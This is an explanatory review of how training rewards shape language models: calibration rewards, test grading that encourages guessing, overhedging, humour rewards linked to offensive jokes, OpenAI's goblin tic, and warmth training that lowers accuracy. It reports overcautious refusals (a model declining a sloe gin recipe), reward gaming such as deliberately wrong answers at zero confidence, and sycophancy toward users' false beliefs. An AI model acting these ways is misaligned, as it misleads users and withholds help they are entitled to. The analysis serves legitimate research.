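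The formula also pushes a model to state extreme confidence instead of its true chance of being right. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of giving the good answer in the table and a 30% chance of giving the poor one. The average adjustment is 0.48(*s* − 0.5), which is greatest when the model states 100% confidence. If the chance of a good answer were below 50%, the best choice would be 0%.

Both methods also use a proxy for correctness. PPO-C treats an answer as good if the reward model scores it above average, so a convincing but false answer can count as good. PPO-M relies on which answer in a pair was preferred, even though both answers may be right or both wrong.

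### Rewards that make honest confidence pay

Forecasters have a standard solution to this problem. A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring predictions so that people get the best average score by stating the probability they actually believe. One example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with lower scores being better. Damani and colleagues combined it with a reward for correct answers:

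$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the stated confidence. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

Stating 70% gives the highest average. More generally, if the chance of being right is *p*, the average reward simplifies to

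$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The second part is a penalty for misstating confidence and is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The first part increases with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The reward for correctness is essential because, with the Brier score alone, a model could score perfectly by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded calibration alone, could encourage this.

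Some other proper scoring rules fail even when combined with the reward for correctness. The logarithmic score, for example, has no upper limit on its penalty for a confident mistake. A model with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 on average for correctness but lose 0.69 under this rule, even if it honestly stated 50% confidence. It would score higher, at 0, by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

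To test their reward, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small pretrained model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. They also tested the model on six other sets of questions, including trivia, mathematics and science.

| Confidence measured | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | ECE on other tests |
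|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, pretrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Stated, after ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Assigned, after ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Stated, after training with the Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correctness, was right 63% of the time and had an expected calibration error of 0.37. We would expect that error if the model stated nearly 100% confidence on every question. Its AUROC of 0.50 fits this explanation, since it means the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Adding the Brier score to the reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

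The third row shows how assigned and stated confidence can differ in the same model. The probabilities the model assigned to its answers separated right answers from wrong ones well, but were generally too high. Damani and colleagues attribute the high probabilities to the model settling on an answer while reasoning. By the time it writes the final answer, the next words are nearly certain, even if the reasoning was wrong.

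Changing the reward improved calibration much more than changing the instructions did. When the researchers asked the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score had an ECE of 0.09 even without this analysis. Skipping the analysis shortened its average response from 249 tokens to 113.

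The calibration error on the other tests was still 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. The method also needs answers that a program can mark as right or wrong, which rules out most advice and creative writing. It trains the stated number but not the wording, so a model could write "This is definitely the answer" and then state 40% confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the approach, using the same combination of correctness and Brier score to train reasoning models.

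### Does right-or-wrong grading encourage guessing?

Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. They argue that models continue to make up facts like this partly because of how the field grades them:

1. Developers optimise models to score well on the main tests.
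2. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".
3. Under this system, guessing always has a better expected score than admitting ignorance, as long as there is some chance of being right.
4. Developers are therefore optimising models to guess.

The third step is arithmetic. A random guess at a birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it earns about 0.003 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. To support the second step, Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its grading guidelines such an answer could still score lower than one with made-up facts.

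"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that adding a test for made-up facts would not solve the problem. A single test can discourage a habit such as starting too many answers with "Certainly", because the opener makes little difference to scores on other tests. But guessing improves scores on nearly all the main tests, and those gains would outweigh the penalty from one new test.

They instead propose changing the existing tests. Each question would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty would be three points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would gain 0.2 points on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 3), but one with a 70% chance would lose 0.2. *Nature* published a version of the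 argument in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

The first step of the argument is less certain than the arithmetic, because a test score changes a model only if developers act on it, and the preprint doesn't measure how much they do. The connection is clearer in reasoning training, where right-or-wrong grading is the reward itself. Damani and colleagues' results offer some support, since ordinary reinforcement learning increased calibration error on the other tests. But the pretrained model's stated confidence was already far too high, so the grading can't be the only cause of overconfidence.

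Grading explains why models guess, but it is a weaker explanation for why their guesses sound certain. If a program checks only whether an answer contains the right date, "I'm guessing, but 30 September" gets the same score as "30 September". A more direct explanation is that raters and reward models prefer unhedged answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument about guessing to reward models and LLM judges for this reason. Changing the tests would not remove this preference.

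Some errors may also remain under any grading system. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid false statements on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the preprint, argues that made-up facts are not inevitable because models can decline to answer. The preprint describes a hypothetical system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise writes "I don't know". It would avoid making things up but would be a poor general assistant. In practice, developers must decide how many right answers they are willing to lose to avoid wrong ones.

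With the proposed thresholds, a model might learn to decline when a question mentions a penalty but keep guessing in ordinary conversations, where people rarely say how sure it should be before answering. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't distinguish between small and large errors. A date that is wrong by a day would lose as many points as one wrong by a century.

### When a model hedges everything

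Making a model hedge every answer would eliminate overconfident wording, but "I may be wrong" at the start of every answer is as uninformative as "I'm certain" would be, because it doesn't help the reader decide which answers to check.

Zhou and colleagues designed a game in which participants saw answers from an imaginary assistant called Marvin and chose whether to rely on each one or look it up. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up scored zero. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so participants would have finished with zero points if Marvin had always sounded certain and they had trusted every answer, or if Marvin had always hedged and they had looked everything up. When Marvin used emphatic phrases for right answers and hedges for wrong ones, participants made the correct choice 97% of the time.

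Zhou and colleagues also tested the effect of making five of Marvin's first 20 answers misleading. In one group, the misleading answers were wrong but sounded certain. Participants chose correctly 76% of the time in the first 20 rounds and 86% in the remaining 30, when Marvin's wording was again reliable. In another group, the misleading answers were right but hedged. Accuracy started lower, at 66%, but rose to 98% in the later rounds. Participants recovered more fully from excessive doubt than from excessive certainty, although they had the advantage of learning after every round whether they had chosen correctly.

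Outside the game, how much harm the two faults do depends on the situation. A wrong answer about the capital of Australia takes a few seconds to check, whereas relying on one about a medicine could be dangerous. But a model that hedges everything can also fail to help. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, instructing models to be cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. When asked for a sloe gin recipe under this instruction, Cohere's Command 52B replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin, then explained how to make ordinary gin. Llama 2 13B Chat gave no recipe even without the instruction, and warned that making sloe gin at home might be illegal.

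Hedges are useful when they are more common on wrong answers than on right ones. Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from 2023 to answer four-option multiple-choice questions and express their certainty. Answers with emphatic phrases were right 53% of the time, and those with hedges 32%. The wording was therefore somewhat informative, but nearly half of the answers that sounded certain were wrong.

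DeVilling suggests matching the wording to the model's confidence. The model would answer plainly when its confidence was above 90%, add a qualification between 60% and 80%, and begin with its uncertainty below 60%. The benefit would depend on how well the confidence figures separated right answers from wrong ones. A model that was right 70% of the time and assigned 70% confidence to each answer would be perfectly calibrated, but this rule would have it add the same qualification to every answer.

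## What is rewarded when a model is trained to be funny or playful

No program can check whether a joke is funny, so a developer who wants a funnier model has to reward a substitute, usually people's votes or the output of a scorer trained on votes. Developers can reward a model more directly for stating its confidence honestly, because a program can check whether it got a date or a sum right.

According to incongruity theory, a joke leads the reader to expect one thing and then delivers another. For example, in "Why did the scarecrow win an award? Because he was outstanding in his field," the answer names an achievement, as the question leads the reader to expect, but the same words also describe a scarecrow standing in a field. Surprise alone isn't enough. "Because of the price of butter" would be more surprising, but it isn't funny because it doesn't fit the question on any reading. Playfulness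 is a looser idea, since a playful answer may have no punchline, only a light tone or an odd metaphor.

Researchers can measure surprise using a model's own probabilities. The surprisal of a punchline with *n* tokens is

$$S = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{everything before it})$$

If a model gave the three tokens of a punchline probabilities of 50%, 10% and 1%, their average surprisal would be (0.69 + 2.30 + 4.61)/3, or about 2.5. The answer about butter would score much higher than the one about the field, so rewarding surprisal alone would train a model to write nonsense. Judging whether an ending fits, and whether the fit is amusing, requires people or a model trained on their judgements.

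### Jokes wear out but their rewards don't

Most jokes are funniest the first time. A reward model usually scores one answer at a time, with no record of what the assistant has already told the user, so a joke would score as high the hundredth time as the first. Optimisation therefore favours a few reliable jokes over many uneven ones.

An early experiment found that ChatGPT had a very small stock of jokes. Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, repeatedly asked it for a joke, using ten different wordings and starting a new conversation each time. Of the 1,008 jokes they received, about 90% were the same 25 puns. One about a scarecrow appeared 140 times, and the four most common jokes made up about half of the total. All 25 already existed and can be found word for word with an ordinary internet search.

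About half of the remaining jokes were variations on the 25, and some of these no longer worked. In one, a man puts his money in a blender because he wants to make time fly, which mixes up a joke about a watch with one about cold hard cash. When Jentzsch and Kersting asked for a joke about cats, ChatGPT used the question-and-answer form of a joke but gave no punchline, saying only that a cat had put its paw in the air to catch a snowflake.

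OpenAI had trained this version of ChatGPT with RLHF, but the experiment can't show that RLHF caused the repetition. The same puns are widespread on the web, so pretraining may already have made them likely. Comparing the model with its pre-RLHF version would have helped separate the two causes.

Tests of joke quality can also fail to reveal that a model has only a small stock of jokes. *Engagement Undermines Safety* (Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Gorenz and Schwarz in which raters found jokes from GPT-3.5, the model family then behind ChatGPT, about as funny as human-written ones. A model with 25 good jokes could do well in any test where each rater reads each joke once. To discourage repetition, a developer would have to score jokes in batches and mark down repeats.

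### Whose votes count

The largest collection of votes on humour comes from a weekly contest in *The New Yorker*. The magazine prints a cartoon without a caption, readers submit thousands of captions, and visitors to its site rate them "funny", "somewhat funny" or "unfunny". Hessel and colleagues suggested in *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) that models trained to rank these captions could supply the feedback for RLHF.

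*Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) released a dataset of eight years of the contest's votes, with more than 250 million ratings of over 2.2 million captions. These votes are useful as a reward only if a model can learn to predict which captions voters will prefer.

*Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could learn the taste of the contest's voters. The model read a description of a cartoon and chose between two captions, one of which had ranked much higher. GPT-4o also received explanations of why each caption was meant to be funny.

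| Judge | Ranks 1–10 against 1000–1009 | Ranks 30–39 against 300–309 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with instructions and examples | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on the voters' rankings | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Average of five human experts | 78% | 61.6% |
| Best human expert | 85.3% | 68% |

The experts saw the cartoons themselves and judged only 50 pairs of each kind, so their figures are less precise than the model's.

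Describing the audience to the model did little. The researchers told GPT-4o to judge as one of nine characters, including a literature student, a lawyer and Bob Mankoff, the cartoon editor who created the contest. On a set of 200 pairs, the best character raised accuracy from 73.5% to 76.5%, which could be chance, and the Mankoff character made no difference. o3-mini did worse with every character. Fine-tuning on 5,580 pairs of captions worked far better.

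Explanations of how the jokes worked weren't enough either. One expert judged that more than 85% of the explanations from OpenAI's o1-preview captured the humour, but adding them to GPT-4o's instructions raised its accuracy by only three points, because the model still lacked information about these particular voters.

Zhou and colleagues trained only a judge of captions, but they suggest using it to improve a model that writes them. The judge would steer the writer towards the taste of people who vote in one magazine's contest. It would also be least reliable at telling one decent caption from another, which is what a model that already writes decent captions most needs from a judge.

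### High humour scores and offensive jokes

Zhou and colleagues warn that humour often comes close to causing offence, and that their method doesn't specifically deal with offensive jokes. Dogra and colleagues, whose work first appeared in October 2025, measured how humour and offence are linked when a pipeline picks jokes for their humour score:

1. They collected jokes from the Reddit forum r/Jokes and kept those that a classifier marked as stereotypical, meaning that they relied on a generalisation about a social group.
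2. They removed the punchlines, discarded any opening that was stereotypical by itself, and sampled 10,000 of the rest.
3. Six open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, completed each opening five times.
4. A scorer trained to predict Reddit upvotes picked the funniest of the five completions.
5. The models also completed the openings while imitating each of 50 famous comedians. This brought the total to about 15 million completions.

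An LLM judge sorted the jokes into three levels of stereotyping and three levels of toxicity (here, insulting or hateful content). The table gives the average humour score of the selected jokes.

| | None | Subtle or mild | Strong or severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | 0.834 | 0.869 | 0.891 |
| Toxicity | 0.844 | 0.863 | 0.900 |

The score rises by about 7% from the lowest level to the highest in both rows. The paper's abstract gives a larger range, 10 to 21%, which is close to the biggest rises in individual models. The largest rise was in Mistral Small, whose mildly toxic jokes scored 20% higher than its non-toxic ones, although its severely toxic jokes scored only 4% higher.

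The scorer predicts the logarithm of a joke's upvotes, so a score 7% higher doesn't mean the joke is 7% funnier. Its predictions correlated with real upvotes at about 0.5, so they accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation. Dogra and colleagues suggest that the scorer may have learned from Reddit's users to rate stereotypical jokes higher.

Scores also varied with the type of stereotype. In one model, OLMo-2 13B, jokes with gender stereotypes averaged 0.780, jokes that mentioned none of the groups studied averaged 0.669, and jokes with racial stereotypes averaged 0.612.

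The LLM judge, which had no training on upvotes, also tended to rate stereotypical and toxic jokes as funnier. It labelled 81% of strongly stereotypical jokes "hilarious", compared with 69% of those without stereotypes. It gave the same label to 83% of severely toxic jokes and 62% of non-toxic ones. The overall correlations were weak, at about 0.10 for stereotyping and 0.21 for toxicity.

Dogra and colleagues argue that the link is causal because the models wrote several punchlines for the same opening. But the average scores come from one selected joke per opening and model, so they mostly compare jokes with different openings. An opening about a marriage may attract both more upvotes and more stereotypes than one about a lamp. To control for this, the researchers would need to compare stereotypical punchlines with the others in each set of five.

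Offensive punchlines might score well because they are more surprising and therefore more incongruous, but the evidence is mixed. Surprisal rose slightly with stereotyping in three of the models, from 2.65 to 2.75. In the three OLMo models it fell from 2.83 to 2.76, meaning that stereotyped endings were slightly more predictable. These changes are smaller than the spread around each average. Dogra and colleagues acknowledge that stereotypes may be predictable in any kind of text, not only jokes.

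### How many of the jokes were offensive?

Imitating a comedian made the models' jokes more offensive on average, but how much more depends on the measuring tool. Dogra and colleagues used a small classifier for each trait as well as the LLM judge.

| Share of jokes marked | Classifier, no comedian | Classifier, comedian | LLM judge, no comedian | LLM judge, comedian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | 54.9% | 59.1% | 57.8% | 58.7% |
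| Toxic | 70.9% | 75.8% | 34.6% | 39.3% |

The classifier marked about twice as many jokes toxic as the LLM judge did. The two may use different thresholds, or the classifier may flag rude words and sensitive subjects that the judge rates as harmless in context. Without human labels for the same jokes, neither figure can be taken as the true share. Both tools measured a rise of nearly five percentage points when the models imitated comedians, so the increase in toxicity is better supported than its level. The evidence for an increase in stereotyping is weaker, because the classifier measured a rise of about four points but the LLM judge measured less than one, with a slight fall in two of the six models.

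Some of the increase may come from the choice of comedians, since several built their acts on offensive material and the model was told to speak exactly like them.

A smaller test on news satire gives further reason to doubt the toxicity figures. Three models had turned serious headlines into satirical ones, and people had rated whether the results were funny. An LLM judge marked about 82% of the original headlines as toxic, so it may have been reacting to grim subjects. For all three models, stereotypes were more common in the satire that people found funny than in the rest, but the counts were small. For GPT-4, the published percentages of 20.5% and 9.1% match 8 of 39 funny headlines and 5 of 55 unfunny ones.

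Dogra and colleagues told two of the models to complete the joke without being offensive, but this helped only partly. The stereotypical share fell from 61% to 52% in one model and from 61% to 44% in the other, and the toxic share fell by two points or less in each. The researchers conclude that offensive material is part of what the models learned about humour. The judge's sensitivity to grim subjects could also explain part of what remained, since the openings of the jokes stayed the same.

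The percentages also may not apply to jokes in general. The openings were neutral in themselves, but each came from a joke that a person had finished with a stereotype. Many of them probably invite that kind of ending, so openings from a random set of jokes might lead to far fewer stereotypes.

Dogra and colleagues didn't train any model on the humour scores, either. They only used the scorer to choose among finished jokes. Training on the scores could turn a small advantage into a habit, as with "Great question!". That would depend on whether offensive punchlines outscore clean ones for the same opening, which the averages don't show.

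A related effect appears in images. PsyPost's *Scientists just found a novel way to uncover AI biases* reports that ChatGPT often added stereotypes when Saumure and colleagues asked it to make a picture funnier. In one case, it changed a white man driving a car into an obese man with oversized glasses. ChatGPT was responding to an instruction, and the example doesn't show whether any reward for humour was involved.

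### OpenAI's "Nerdy" personality

OpenAI trained models on a reward for playfulness, and as a result they filled their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traces how this happened.

ChatGPT offered users a choice of personalities, including one called "Nerdy". Its system prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and told the model to undercut pretension through playful language. OpenAI also used a reward during reinforcement learning to encourage this style.

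The first sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked the team to include them in the check. The word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more common, but OpenAI was not especially alarmed. It doesn't give the starting rates, so these figures don't show how often a typical user would have seen either word.

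After a larger increase in mentions of "goblin" with GPT-5.4, OpenAI looked at which answers contained the word. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

| | Responses | Mentions of "goblin" | Mentions per 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 2,500 | 667 | 267 |
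| Everything else | 97,500 | 333 | 3.4 |

The rate in Nerdy was about 78 times the rate elsewhere, whatever totals we assume. That gap doesn't measure the effect of the reward alone, because the system prompt asked for playful language, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk about fantasy games more than other users.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to examine the reward itself. The team compared answers written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with those words higher. A difference in subject matter can't easily explain this, because both sets of answers came from the same tasks. But OpenAI doesn't report in the post how many datasets it audited or how large the difference in score was.

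A metaphor about a goblin is an easy way to sound playful, so creature words had become a proxy for the style OpenAI wanted. The post doesn't explain why the reward favoured goblins in particular. One online commentator suggested that the source was a popular blog post that called GPT-5 a "research goblin", but withdrew the idea after learning that people had noticed goblins months before that blog post appeared.

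### How the goblins spread

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblins also appeared in answers without it. OpenAI tracked how often the creatures appeared during training, with and without the prompt, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the prompt had tripled from 3% to 9%, the rate without it might have tripled from 0.05% to 0.15%.

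OpenAI doesn't describe the mechanism, but the way a model picks words suggests one. At each step, the model gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If training adds the same amount to the score for "goblin" in every setting, the odds of that word rise by the same factor everywhere. To limit the rise to the Nerdy setting, the model would have to learn that goblins belong only there, and nothing in the reward penalised goblins elsewhere.

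Later training probably made the habit stronger. Developers often use one model's answers as SFT examples for another. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

Optimisation has little effect on a very rare habit, but training each new model on the last one's outputs can make the habit common enough to grow. Suppose each round of training multiplies the odds that a response mentions a goblin by five, and the next model starts at the rate where the last one finished.

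| Round | Answers with a goblin |
|---|---|
| Start | 0.1% |
| After one | 0.5% |
| After two | 2.4% |
| After three | 11% |

These numbers are invented, and real training data comes from many sources, which would dilute the effect. But the example shows how a habit could stay too rare to notice for a while and then become obvious within a few versions.

### The repairs

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. Mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4's answers then dropped, as expected, since that personality had produced two-thirds of them. The company also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data that contained creature words.

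These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already begun training. It never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. When employees noticed the mentions in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction there to suppress them. The post also includes a command that removes the instruction for users who prefer to keep them.

GPT-5.5 is useful evidence that the habit no longer depended on the personality prompt. Together with the audit of the reward and the matching rise in both settings, it makes OpenAI's explanation plausible but doesn't prove it, because something else in training could have made goblins more common with and without the prompt. The clearest test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and compare their answers when the personality is off. OpenAI reports no such test. All the figures are its own measurements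 of its own products, and outsiders can't check them without access to its training records.

Some online commentators called the fix superficial. They thought it removed one unwanted behaviour but left the underlying problem, a reinforcement learning process that OpenAI understood poorly. One added that a far more capable system might not let its developers reverse such a mistake.

The criticism applies to some of the fixes more than others. The instruction in Codex hides the habit and leaves the model unchanged, while removing the reward addresses what OpenAI believes was the original cause. Filtering by creature words should keep known tics out of later models, but it can't catch one that nobody has noticed, and the raccoons and pigeons were found only because somebody kept looking.

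OpenAI says the investigation produced new tools for auditing its models' behaviour, but it doesn't say whether it now tests each style reward for side effects before release. One such test would compare word frequencies before and after training, with the personality switched off. Checking every word, not just suspect ones, could have picked up the goblins without a researcher happening to notice them first.

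## Warm tone and its cost in accuracy

OpenAI's reward for playfulness led its models to mention goblins often, which was mostly harmless. It would be more serious if training a tone made a model's answers less accurate. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026, *Nature*) tests whether training for warmth has this effect. It is the main test so far of whether developers can train a tone without affecting factual accuracy.

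They define warmth by the friendliness and good intent that users infer from a model's outputs, and they also count signs of trustworthiness and sociability. The idea comes from social psychology, where warmth is a judgement about whether someone means to help or harm. It differs from some neighbouring ideas:

- Politeness is a matter of manners. "We regret that your application was unsuccessful" is polite but cold.
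- Empathy is a response to what someone feels. "Have a lovely time at the beach!" is warm, but there is no distress or joy in it to share.
- Agreement is endorsing what someone says, which a cold answer such as "Correct." can do as well as a warm one.

In practice, warmth is harder to separate from agreement with the user's beliefs. To make answers warmer, Ibrahim and colleagues added expressions of empathy, words such as "we", informal phrasing and validating language. A sentence like "your worry makes sense" validates a feeling, but a reader could take it as support for the belief behind the worry.

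### Five models, retrained to sound warm

Ibrahim and colleagues sampled 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 answers, from ShareGPT, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. They balanced the sample across six types of request. They then had GPT-4o rewrite every answer in a warmer style, with instructions to keep its exact meaning and factual accuracy, and used SFT to train five models on the rewrites: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o.

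The researchers measured warmth with SocioT Warmth, which uses an older model, GPT-2, to compare how probable a text is after a phrase such as "My friend said" with how probable it is after "The stranger said". The scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so they tested each model after two passes. Human raters also found the retrained models' answers warmer.

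Each model then answered questions in ordinary prose. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the team checked a sample of its marks against human ones.

| Test | Subject | Questions | Rise in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical exam questions, reworded as a user might ask them | 500 | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 500 | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 125 | 5.4 points |
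| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 500 | 4.9 points |

A regression that allowed for differences between models and tests put the average rise in error rate at 7.43 percentage points. Some errors were cheerful in tone. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's (2026) web summary of the work, a warm model was asked about the false claim that coughing can stop a heart attack, and it called coughing "an interesting response" that can sometimes provide relief.

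The team also added a sentence to each question, such as a remark about the user's mood or a wrong guess at the answer. The next table shows how much higher the warm models' error rate was than the original models'.

| Added to the question | Gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 points |
| A false belief | 11 points |
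| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Anger and happiness made no significant difference to the gap. Increased sycophancy accounts for roughly four of the 11 points for false beliefs, because the warm models already made about seven points more errors when the user expressed no belief.

The paper's abstract gives a much larger figure, a rise of 10 to 30 points, without specifying which comparisons it covers. That range must refer to the worse combinations of model, test and added sentence, since none of the four tests averaged a rise of even 10 points. In a press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) go further from the average by saying that warmth makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate".

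Percentages and percentage points also give different impressions of the same result. If a model starts with 12% of its answers wrong, a rise of 7.43 points takes it to about 19%. That is 62% more errors, but only 8% fewer correct answers. (The average relative rise in errors in the experiment was 60.3%.)

### What the controls rule out

Retraining can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with tone. Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks for this.

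The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and on GSM8K, a mathematics test, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. So most of the models had not simply become less capable. But these tests require answers in a set format, and retraining could still have harmed the free-form answers that the main tests used.

**Refusals.** Warm and original models declined harmful requests at similar rates, which makes a general collapse of safeguards an unlikely cause.

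The warm models wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and error rates rose by 0.32 points for every 100 characters fewer. The 143-character difference therefore accounts for about half a point. After controlling for length, the warm models' error rate was still 6.99 points higher.

**Cold retraining.** This is the most important control. The team had the same conversations rewritten in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral style, and trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' results ranged from 3 points more errors than the originals to 13 points fewer. They beat the warm models by a statistically significant margin in 79% of the conditions. If training on old ChatGPT conversations were enough to cause the errors, the cold models should have made them too. (The 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes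 them less reliable*, had cold versions of only two models, and GPT-4o was added for publication.)

The team also used a system prompt to tell the same three models to be warm, without retraining them. Errors rose again, though the increase was smaller and less consistent. The largest drops in accuracy, 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, came when the user stated a false belief.

A weakness of the cold control is that cold answers are more direct as well as less friendly, and directness may itself improve accuracy, as Llama-70b's gains suggest. Comparing warm with cold could then exaggerate how much warmth reduces accuracy. A better control would train on the original ChatGPT answers without rewriting them.

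### A control with the answers left alone

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) ran that control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, published in October. They built a larger ShareGPT set of 15,870 conversations and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on it, once with the original answers and once with warm rewrites. Each cell below gives the change in score, in percentage points, first after training on the original answers and then after training on the warm ones.

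| Model | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −9, −9 | −2, −6 | −2, −3 |
| Qwen3-8B | −9, −6 | −5, −9 | −3, −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | −3, −2 | −14, −5 | −10, −9 |

Averaged over these nine comparisons, the loss was 6.3 points with the original answers and 5.9 with the warm ones, so warm rewriting made no overall difference. Shi and colleagues conclude that the loss comes mainly from a mismatch between the long conversations in the training data and the single-question tests.

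This is a serious objection, but it doesn't overturn the *Nature* result. Shi and colleagues trained on about five times as much conversation (counting repeated passes) as Ibrahim and colleagues used for their open models, and at twice the learning rate. Heavier training could damage the models' general performance enough to hide the effect of tone. The models Shi and colleagues used were also small, and Llama-8b was the one model whose general knowledge suffered in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment. Two of the three tests in the table were multiple-choice, the format in which Ibrahim and colleagues found little harm. The third, TriviaQA, required an exact match with the reference answer.

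A mismatch in the data also doesn't explain why the cold models stayed accurate. Neither team ran the experiment that would settle the matter, which would repeat the original, with its larger models and free-form answers, and add a version trained on the untouched ChatGPT answers.

The replication provides little evidence about false beliefs, because the untrained Llama model resisted the user's view only 3.7% of the time on its sycophancy test, and warmth could hardly lower that rate further.

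Shi and colleagues also criticise SocioT Warmth. When people had judged which of two answers was more empathetic, that answer got the higher score only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing. "OK." scored higher than a long, sympathetic reply. These results are a good reason not to use SocioT Warmth to measure empathy, but warmth is a different quality, and Ibrahim and colleagues used human ratings to confirm that their models became warmer.

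### Did the rewriting change the content?

If GPT-4o added new claims when it rewrote the answers in a warmer tone, the models may have learned to make unsupported claims along with the tone. Ibrahim and colleagues compared 50 randomly chosen rewritten messages with the originals. Even if all 50 were faithful, up to about 6% of the full set could be unfaithful.

Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026) show how easily this happens. In *From Generation to Collaboration*, they had language models make 163 doctors' replies to prostate surgery patients more empathetic. They then split each version into separate medical facts and calculated two figures:

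$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{original facts still present}}{\text{all original facts}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{edited facts supported by the original}}{\text{all edited facts}}$$

Low recall means the edit lost information, and low precision means it added some. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the editor, precision fell from 0.91 when the instruction asked for an empathetic reply to 0.80 for a highly empathetic one and 0.78 for an extremely empathetic one, while recall stayed about the same. So asking for more empathy mainly led the model to add claims.

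An automated check counted the additions, and human checkers agreed with about 84% of those it flagged in one model's edits. Not all of the additions were false, but two urologists who reviewed 163 edits by a small Llama model flagged 32 as possible fabrications or clinical inaccuracies, including follow-up appointments that the doctor had never suggested.

These figures come from short medical replies and a different editor, so they don't carry over to the ShareGPT rewrites, but they make it doubtful that an instruction to preserve content is enough to preserve it. The *Nature* study also used a strong warmth instruction, which was to write in the manner of the user's "closest and most supportive friend". Altered content could therefore explain part of the 7.43 points, but not the losses from the system prompt, since those models were not trained on the rewritten answers.

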